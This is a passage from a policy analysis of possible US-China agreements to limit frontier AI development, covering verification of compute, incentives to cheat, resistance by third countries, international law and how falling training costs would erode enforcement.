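Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state beyond what it would have if the agreement collapsed. *G* is what the state would gain from a successful effort, and *k* is what the effort costs.

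Suppose cheating costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and the agreement is worth 10. If success would bring 30, monitors need to detect only 11% of failed attempts to deter cheating. If success would bring 60, they need to detect 44%. At 110 they would have to detect every failed attempt, and above that even perfect detection would not be enough. A government that expected superintelligence to settle its rivalry permanently could easily value success that highly.

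The second requirement explains why a state with nothing to hide might still keep inspectors out. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman prove that a state in their model will stay closed to inspectors even when everyone knows it is arming, in order to protect its advantages in a possible war.

Coe and Vaynman find the same motive in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The naval treaties succeeded for a time because spies could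 count battleships. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered weapons that each could monitor on its own. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. They found that the superpowers agreed to inspections in the few cases where inspections revealed little beyond whether each side was complying.

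Researchers disagree about whether AI would be one of those cases. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for limiting its military ones. Agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" where neither condition holds. Inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a model, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed.

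Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI systems recognisable, for example by requiring them to carry technical markers or run on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets. The cartel would make deception harder but would not limit what anyone's AI could do.

Katzke and Futerman use the same two conditions to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. A project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work, and no economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist. Governments could keep the chips for large training runs separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about the military systems. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites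 or needed much less computation.

Their optimism applies to a narrow ban. Under the much lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to examine far more of companies' ordinary commercial work. A higher ceiling would expose fewer secrets but would leave less time between a breach and a dangerous system.

### What the two powers could learn about each other

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China might check on each other, assuming both were serious about an agreement but either might use all the resources of a state to cheat. They conclude that verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments grant enough access. Most of the technical methods they describe would need years of research, but inspectors inside data centres could often be used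 instead.

| What one power wants to know | What checks could show | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Where the other's AI chips are | Inspectors could count chips at declared sites, and cameras could show that none left | Earlier stockpiles, smuggled chips and chips at closed military sites |
| Whether known chips are training a forbidden model | Records of each chip's work could account for its time, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it | Disguised work, or training spread over many small clusters |
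| What a declared model can do | Both sides could run agreed tests on secure hardware | Abilities that the tests miss |
| Whether a secret research programme exists | Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal one | A small, well-guarded programme |
| Whether the other has deleted a dangerous model | Very little | Any copy of the parameters |
| Whether the other would punish its own partners | Its past behaviour gives some indication | Its intentions |

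Scher and Thiergart would find chips by tracking them from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres, because so few companies make chips. Engineers could also build chips that report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. These chips would first need better protection against tampering, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

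One promising way to prevent large training runs is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of users' questions and answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would not need to see anyone's code to check these links.

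A secure processor beside each AI chip could check the chip's work in more detail without revealing secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Barnett says that if the technical methods failed, each government could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but both would then lose the use of existing AI as well.

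Even a small error in counting computing power could hide a large training run, especially in the United States. Epoch AI's figures from late 2025 imply, very roughly, that the United States had the computing power of 14 million H100s and China that of 2 million. If inspectors missed 1% of the American total, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks, while 1% of China's total would need almost four months. But smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power, so inspectors there would start with worse records.

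The timing of an agreement affects what its inspectors would have to find. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. An agreement made before the first dangerous model existed could concentrate on large clusters, but a later one would also have to control small ones, because neither government could prove that it had deleted every copy of the model.

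Inspections could show that a government's partner had broken the rules, but they could not establish that the government would act against it. Evidence of a violation would make inaction more embarrassing, but governments have often accepted that embarrassment.

### American and Chinese reasons to cheat

The United States would be giving up the stronger position. It has most of the chips, and McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit, put its lead at about eight months. Because the United States would be more likely to win a race, it would have more reason than China to think that winning was worth the risk. Chinese leaders would also know that if the agreement collapsed, the United States could resume training runs on a scale that China could not match.

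China would be accepting second place, at least for a time. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting dangerous models. A halt would partly appeal to them because it would stop the American lead from growing. They could also use the time to build up their chip industry. American officials would probably suspect them of doing so even if China kept every rule, and might start preparing to leave the arrangement.

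The two governments may want different things from AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that Xi has told China to "take the lead and win advantages" in the field, and finds that leading Chinese developers think less about human-level AI than American ones do. If so, Beijing has less reason to race towards superintelligence but also less reason to fear it, and a low limit on training would interfere with the economic uses it cares about more.

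Each country can find evidence in the history of arms control that the other negotiates for advantage. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their lead, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. They have a point about great powers. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, the United States has consistently pushed for treaties that preserved its own advantages. President Eisenhower's proposal to let the superpowers fly over each other's territory would have given the United States much intelligence when the Soviet Union's security depended on hiding its weakness.

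Changes of leadership make promises from both countries less reliable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One obstacle is what they call type shift, where new leaders with different aims take over. Another is power shift, where a government gains an overwhelming advantage and a penalty that once looked severe may come to look trivial. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

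A promise not to build such AI would have the same weaknesses. American policy can change every four years. Trump, for example, abandoned the nuclear agreement his predecessor had made with Iran. China's leadership changes less often, but fewer courts, legislators and journalists could obstruct a Chinese leader who changed his mind. Political change can also help. In a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example during a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

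Companies would push both governments towards weaker rules. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. The people who end up running these companies tend to believe in advanced AI, and they may expect enormous personal rewards from it. Barnett also worries that companies could use their own models to influence public opinion. Chip sellers have an interest in keeping their foreign customers. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than in the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and their industry association warned that export controls could damage the industry without making the United States safer. Companies with large customers in a third country would probably make the same argument against cutting it off.

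Chinese companies also want to sell AI abroad and have complained about American chip controls. The Chinese government can overrule its companies more directly, but this does not make it a safer partner, because it could also tell them to help it cheat and to keep quiet.

### Sceptics and their critics

McGuire thinks the United States and China cannot reach an effective agreement on AI safety as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He writes that when the two governments held talks on AI in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that China has never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet leaders learned how close they could come to catastrophe. Within nine months of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed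 on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban.

McGuire's argument is partly persuasive, since the superpowers' earlier cooperation in creating the IAEA had not slowed their own arms race. But he also says that any agreement with China would be impossible to verify, and he does not explain why. Scher and Thiergart give detailed reasons to think that inspectors could verify much if both governments let them in. McGuire's claim would be more convincing as a prediction that China, or the United States, would refuse to admit inspectors.

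McGuire would respond to China's reluctance with "maximum pressure". Tighter export controls could stretch the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, and a frightened China might then accept limits on itself to get modest ones on the United States. This might well make China more interested in an agreement, but the United States would be less interested because it would have a longer lead to give up. Pressure on China would also do little to help joint enforcement. A Chinese government struggling to get chips would not be eager to help Washington deny them to others, and it could retaliate by helping any country that Washington tried to restrain.

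The R Street Institute, which opposes any binding agreement with China, warns that if Washington limits its own companies, other nations can catch up or move ahead. Joint enforcement is meant to prevent that, so the warning applies mainly to an agreement without joint enforcement. The institute also objects to letting the Treasury lead the American side, because officials who usually handle tariffs and currencies might accept binding limits just to have something to announce at a summit.

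Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, agrees that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, but he expects more from talks. He wants each country to make its own AI safer out of self-interest and to tell the other how. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Experts can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. In the worked game, such conversations could gradually raise each power's confidence that the other would hold back.

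Sheehan and McGuire both reject any trade of chips for safety. Sheehan argues that China would make only half-hearted efforts if it saw safety as a concession. That makes sense for a dialogue about testing models, but joint enforcement would require China to give up sales and strain relations with friendly countries, and Beijing would probably ask for something in return. It has asked most often for access to American chips.

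In reply to the fear that leaders would not enforce the rules, Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to stop others. The worked game gives this some support. Suppose the rival holds back with a probability of 0.8, and better enforcement raises the chance that third countries do so from 0.7 to 0.9. Better enforcement is then worth an average of 0.48 to a power that is holding back, three times the 0.16 it is worth to one that is racing.

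But each power would get that gain no matter which of them did the enforcing, so each might leave the unpleasant work to the other. Even a president who feared superintelligence in general might believe an ally's claim that its own project was harmless. Barnett himself lists leaders' reluctance to commit to using force as one way a restraint agreement could fail.

The case for mutual containment is that winning a race to build powerful AI would not make either country safe. Even if the United States built a powerful system first and kept it under control, it would be in danger if China later built one that could disrupt American nuclear command in even a few per cent of attempts. Having the better system would not remove that danger. China has the same reason to fear American systems. Each country therefore needs the other to stop short of certain capabilities and to prove that it has done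 so, whichever is ahead.

The winner of a race would have more power to demand such proof, which is McGuire's reason for extending the lead. But it would first have to get through a period in which its rival could see it winning and might attack. After winning, it would still need inspection methods to check that a large, hostile, nuclear-armed country was not building the same thing, and the two governments could have developed those methods together before the race.

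## Why might other countries refuse, and how could they resist?

Even if the United States and China kept every promise to each other, about 190 other governments would have to accept their rules or withstand pressure to do so. Most of them could not build advanced AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, counts only 32 countries with data centres suited to developing it and more than 150 with none. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have internet access, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Enforcement would mainly target perhaps ten countries that have money, engineers or chips.

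### Who could build advanced AI, and who could only host it

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a way to sort countries by their hardware. A "Compute North" has enough to develop AI, a "Compute South" has enough to run models that others developed, and a "Compute Desert" has too little for either. But hardware alone can be a misleading measure of what a country can do, because a foreign company may control the chips and the country may have nobody who can train a large model.

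No third country could match the United States or China in AI today. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that none is on a credible path to independent frontier AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) tracks 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and finds that the models these countries train from scratch lag far behind. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

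The table's gigawatt (GW) totals come from announcements collected in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and developers may never build some of the announced sites. Its counts of notable language models come from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data and lists 104 for the United States and 62 for China.

| Country | Models | Data centres | Build or host? |
|---|---|---|---|
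| South Korea | Nine notable language models in 2025 | 4 GW announced | Could build |
| France | Mistral's open-weight models | 44 megawatts near Paris, far more planned | Could build |
| United Kingdom | Two notable language models in 2025 | Several public supercomputers | Could build on a small scale |
| Japan | National models for chosen purposes | At least four advanced centres | Could build on a small scale |
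| India | Sarvam, trained on Indian languages, and Param2 | 5 GW announced | Mainly host, with modest models of its own |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models | 5 GW announced | Mainly host |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic-language models | 3.5 GW announced | Mainly host |

A country far from the frontier can still break a strict limit. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes A.X K1, a model that a group led by SK Telecom trained with South Korean government funding. The model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so this run took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. It needed at most 1,536 Nvidia chips and about 73 days. Under that treaty, South Korea would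 have to give up training on a scale it has already achieved and published.

France could go further. Mistral, its leading AI company, borrowed $830 million to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Each chip is roughly equivalent to two and a half H100s, so together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. They would still be about 0.2% of the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

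Mistral also plans a Swedish campus that should open in 2027 with 250 megawatts, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI met un deuxième pied (et 1,2 milliard d'euros) dans l'infrastructure*. Bug's *Mistral prikuplja 750 mln eura za podatkovni centar kod Pariza* reports that it plans a French campus of up to 1.4 gigawatts before 2030. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, but La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) notes that it still gets its critical chips from an American supplier.

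*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Isambard-AI and other public supercomputers in Britain. Google DeepMind is also based there, though an American company owns it. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers fully home-grown AI unrealistic for Britain. Japan has more funding. Together with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed investment that CNAS could trace.

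Israel invests heavily in military robotics and autonomous weapons, and Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there, many of them working on the equipment that connects AI chips to each other. In Russia, Sberbank and Yandex train Russian-language models, but sanctions have left them dependent on old, smuggled or Chinese hardware.

The UAE is a good example of a host that depends on American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it with the United States as the most competitive place for data centres, largely because companies can get electricity there quickly. Yet Abu Dhabi's government cloud has only a little over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it runs on systems from Oracle, an American company. To get the planned 5 GW campus, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains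 that in such projects the partner decides how AI is used, but the United States largely controls the underlying chips, models and cloud services. Washington could probably halt a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi with a few phone calls, whereas in France it would need the French government's help.

### Why they might refuse

Few third countries are trying to build superintelligence. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, and notes that Mistral has criticised a "religious" obsession with human-level AI. Other governments want AI for public services, economic growth, defence or their own languages. A low ceiling on training would harm them far more than a narrow ban on superintelligence, because it would restrict programmes that ministers have announced and paid for.

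Many countries would distrust the United States and China as enforcers, whatever the limit. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost tools in the middle of their work, and foreign users got the more widely used model back only on 1 July. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

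Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. The comparison suggests that a threat to withhold AI could lead even friendly countries to build what the enforcers wanted to prevent, although a rival to Nvidia would be much harder to create than a set of satellites.

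Other countries have similar doubts about China. Its laws require companies that store data there to give the state access, and it could stop its developers from publishing models at any time. An agreement between China and the United States would be unlikely to reassure South Korea's lead AI strategist. Chatham House reports that he wants his country to control every part of the technology, to free it from the "neo-imperialism" of the contest between the two powers.

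Countries would lose more by staying permanently behind in AI than they did by going without nuclear weapons. The NPT kept most countries from acquiring one kind of weapon, and Sweden and Japan became rich without it. If only two countries had a superintelligence they could control, they could develop medicines, machines and weapons faster than anyone else. Other countries might have to buy these or go without, with no prospect of catching up. The research organisation Forethought mentions the possibility that the United States would produce 99% of the world's output.

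Forethought also gives reasons to expect a milder outcome. AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States, and competing AI companies might have to sell cheaply, assuming they remain free to sell. Under limits on all countries, nobody would have superintelligence, so the argument would lose most of its force for as long as the halt lasted. Third countries would then ask who gets to build first when the halt ends, since under the draft treaty the two members of the Executive Council would have all of the votes and most of the chips.

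Governments have also heard promises of later equality before. The NPT's promise of disarmament talks, in Article VI, has no deadline, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than fifty years later. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India stayed out of the NPT partly because of this double standard, which Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian official, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. A plan for the United States and China to restrain themselves later would meet the same complaint.

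### What international law would allow

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. A treaty between the United States and China could therefore stop both from selling chips to Brazil, but it could not oblige Brazil to close a laboratory. If they got Brazil to sign by unlawfully threatening force, the treaty would be void under Article 52. Developing countries wanted that article to cover economic pressure too, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it.

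Refusing to sell to a country is legally the safest way to pressure it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua broke a treaty between the two countries, but not the general rule against interfering in another state's affairs. Countries can challenge export bans under trade agreements, but most of these agreements have exceptions for national security.

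Force is much harder to justify. The United Nations Charter bans its threat or use except with the Security Council's permission or in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the draft treaty, in the *If Anyone Builds It* version, would have members recognise that superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen. A training run in a civilian data centre is very different from such an attack, even if the fears about it are correct.

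Attacking a country to enforce limits on AI could bring international condemnation. In the nearest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and argued that it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to object to such a strike, but a target country outside the agreement could still object.

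The Security Council could impose limits without each country's consent, because its binding decisions apply to every member of the United Nations. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to deny support to private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such groups. It was unusual for the council to make a general rule for the whole world, and several governments objected that fifteen countries should not legislate for the rest. Many states have been slow to implement the resolution. A similar resolution could give AI limits on non-state actors a firm legal basis, but Resolution 1540 did not restrict states' own weapons.

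A Security Council resolution restricting state programmes would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Britain, France and Russia can each veto, and each could be a target. France, for example, would be voting on whether Mistral could keep training large models. The United States and China could exempt the three, but the privileged states would then be the same five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, and India, Japan and Brazil would probably object.

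### What joint enforcement would ask of China

China has made many of these objections itself. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution sponsored by China on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure.

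Joint enforcement could require China to refuse chips to one of those developing countries, to accept American sanctions against it, and perhaps to keep silent while American aircraft bombed its data centre. China would also have to give up some influence. CNAS found that national AI projects in six countries were built on Chinese models: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. A halt that stopped Chinese companies from publishing better models would make China less useful to such partners.

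China distinguishes sanctions approved by the Security Council from those the United States imposes alone, and it voted for Security Council sanctions against North Korea. It could defend an AI agreement with equal limits, a United Nations mandate and generous access to permitted systems without abandoning much of what it has said. If the limits applied only to other countries, China would have to explain why countries with equal rights to develop AI could not go as far as it already had.

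### How they could resist

Countries between two rivals can bargain with both. Saudi Arabia has aligned its state AI company, HUMAIN, with American technology rules, while its government uses Huawei's cloud services. Joint enforcement would remove this freedom if both powers kept to it, so a government that expected an agreement would do best to bargain early, perhaps by offering one power a military base or access to a large market in return for an exemption. After the agreement, it could still turn to whichever power was less committed to enforcement. For a major oil exporter, that might be China.

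The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could withhold the machines, materials, memory and fabrication that AI chips require. If the United States and China were racing ahead and restraining only others, losing these supplies would hurt them within months, because their new data centres would stand empty. If every country had agreed to stop, withholding supplies would mainly reduce the number of chips in the world, which the United States and China would want anyway.

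Since December 2023, the European Union has been able to retaliate against a country that uses economic pressure to change a member's policy, by restricting trade, investment and public contracts with it. A large majority of member governments must first agree that coercion has occurred, so France could not trigger this alone, though it might find allies in industry. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML among five big European companies that have bought future computing capacity from Mistral, so ASML has a stake in French AI as well as in its sales to American and Asian chipmakers.

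A country could also stockpile chips or models. Gigawatt-scale data centres announced outside the United States, China and Europe total almost 24 GW, according to Europe 2031. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) identified only 13.8 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2024. But most of the chips would have to come from American companies, which would see the orders and could be told to stop deliveries. Models are much easier to stockpile, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of open-weight models, and enough hardware to run them, in case the download sites close.

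A halt in the United States and China would put many of the world's best AI researchers out of work, and another country could hire them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, considers this a serious danger because so few people can advance frontier AI. Its draft agreement would forbid citizens of member countries to fund, teach or join banned research anywhere, and those who did could be arrested. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive to hire away.

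Arresting researchers would be difficult, because countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement and stayed there would be fairly safe. A group of such researchers without many chips could not train a frontier model soon, but it could work on getting more from the chips it had. MIRI thinks a rogue state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the member countries' advantage this way.

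Nuclear weapons would protect a data centre from bombs but not from an embargo. Nuclear-armed countries also differ in how much they depend on the United States. France builds and maintains its own missiles, whereas Britain draws its submarine missiles from a stock it shares with the United States and relies on American facilities to service them. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, so the United States would be threatening countries that rely on it for protection from China and North Korea. A threat to bomb data centres could persuade such countries that they needed their own nuclear weapons, which would weaken the nuclear nonproliferation regime while the United States and China were building a similar one for AI.

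### Uniting against the superpowers or siding with one

Third countries might resist more effectively as a group. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country's research became more dangerous, all members would raise the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to embargoes and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to attack in self-defence, but that claim would face the same legal objections as a superpower's.

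The coalition would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would narrowly qualify, with roughly 21% of output at market exchange rates and 23% of population. Without India, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would have enough output but less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need several large developing countries to join them.

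The coalition's designers hope that as it grew, each superpower would see that it could badly damage the other by joining. Both might then prefer to join early rather than be the last one outside. The resulting rules would be much the same as the draft treaty's, since the proposal would use that treaty's system of checks. The coalition threatens joint enforcement only if the two powers mean to exempt themselves. If they accepted equal limits, its members would be natural partners in enforcing them.

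Washington could weaken the coalition by dealing with each member separately. Suppose American retaliation does 10 units of harm to the coalition and ten members share this equally, so that each loses 1. Washington then offers any member that leaves an exemption and a reward worth 2. Leaving is better than staying by 3, so the coalition must threaten leavers with a penalty larger than 3. If five leave anyway, each of the remaining five loses 2, and fewer members are left to punish the next one to leave. Sweden and Switzerland gave way over CoCom partly because each faced the United States alone.

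Heavy penalties for desertion could help, but only if members believed in the cause strongly enough to impose them on an ally. A government that had joined for better trade terms would be easier to buy off than one convinced that superintelligence would mean extinction or permanent rule by someone else. Timing also matters, because the middle-power proposal concedes that even total economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed it was close to winning.

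Forethought advises the opposite course for democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. They should help the United States beat China and insist on access to the best American AI in return, rather than try to build frontier models themselves. To secure the bargain, they could host data centres for American AI companies, buy shares in those companies, and keep China available as an alternative supplier and customer. Much later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington cut them off. As a second safeguard, they would press for any superintelligence to be built to refuse to help crush other countries.

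The coalition's designers call this kind of strategy the "Vassal's Wager", because the weaker country bets that its patron will respect its independence after winning. Forethought tries to improve the odds, but its advice relies almost entirely on leverage from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. If the two agreed to enforce limits together, a country that Washington cut off could no longer turn to China. Allies that had followed the advice would have good reason to oppose such an agreement, but those that had given up their own frontier development would have little left to resist it with.

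### What might win their consent

Many governments would probably accept dependable access to AI in place of the freedom to build it. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, considers complete independence unrealistic for most nations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the frontier may gain more by adopting AI quickly than by controlling it. MIRI suggests that the coalition let members use its computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and that richer members pay most of the cost of monitoring. This could be a better deal for a country such as Kenya than any it could get without an agreement. After June 2026, it would want a guarantee that no single government could cut off its access.

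South Korea and France would be harder to satisfy with access alone, because they can already build some AI themselves and would want a vote. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council admit other states that have leverage over AI, but the two founders would decide when. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a better model. Its members can tighten its limits over some objections, but only with a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. The United States and China would probably insist on keeping a veto over inspections and force, but they could still let others help set the ceilings, approve civilian projects and judge complaints.

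Security guarantees would matter most to countries that feared a neighbour. They would have to be stronger than those Ukraine received in 1994, when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders but not to defend them, and Russia invaded twice. Japan already has a defence treaty with the United States, but it would want to know whether the United States would still confront China over an AI-assisted attack if doing so might end the US-China agreement. Japan might value a written answer more than extra chips.

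Applying the same limits to the United States and China would do the most to answer the charge of hypocrisy. It would also make their other offers more believable, because two powers that had already accepted inspectors would have less to hide from voting members. South Korea would still have to stop training models like A.X K1 if the ceiling were as low as Scher and colleagues propose, and a government that doubted the danger would see no reason to stop. But a French president would find it far easier to defend a limit on Mistral in parliament if OpenAI and DeepSeek faced the same one.

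## How long could coercion keep working as AI becomes cheaper to build?

The United States and China could still refuse chips to a country that rejected every offer. That would hold the country back only while training dangerous AI takes many chips and the two powers can find the sites that house them. Neither condition is permanent, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance.

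### What sixteen chips could do

A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations a second) would need about 29,000 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. A thousand H100s would take a month. The sixteen that the treaty would leave unmonitored would take five years. The treaty's commentary gives a figure of two years, based on a faster 8-bit format and 50% efficiency.

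If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of 27 after three years. Sixteen chips could then train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in about 68 days. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they could do so in about 30 days after one year.

Capabilities that require more compute today would take longer to come within reach. If a capability requires *C* FLOP today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, it will require only *c* FLOP after log(*C*/*c*) / log(*r*) years. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require only 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years if *r* is 3, two years if it is 10, and just over one year if it is 60.

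Whether the enforcers could find a forbidden project depends on its size. The second column below gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues. The training times again assume 40% efficiency.

| H100s in one place | How easily enforcers could find them | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, because of the buildings and the power they draw | 7 hours | 1 month |
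| 10,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence services | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | Harder still | 5 years | 500 years |

The enforcers could probably find a site large enough for a 10²⁶-FLOP run, but they might miss one that could only handle a 10²⁴-FLOP run. The higher ceiling would therefore be easier to police, and it also suits export controls better. It would become harder to police over time, because if the number of chips a project needs falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold about every two years, which moves the project down one row of the table. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

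### Why estimates of the rate differ so much

Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Most researchers infer the rate from models that companies have already released. For each model they need the training computation, a measure of ability and a date, and they often have to guess the computation figure.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews these estimates, shows how badly a few data points can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 244 million-fold in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data, but some of these models assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, argues that this assumption could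 make an estimate up to nine times too high.

The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least computation and fits a line to them. The average slope, with weights chosen by judgement, is sixtyfold per year, but the median is only sixteenfold. The paper's forecast for the following year was twentyfold, with an 80% range from twofold to two hundredfold.

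These rates measure how quickly followers catch up with abilities that others already have. A follower can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation, though researchers usually don't count the computation used to train the teacher. After a halt, a third country would have no model more advanced than the leaders' last ones to copy, so the highest estimates probably overstate how quickly it could surpass them.

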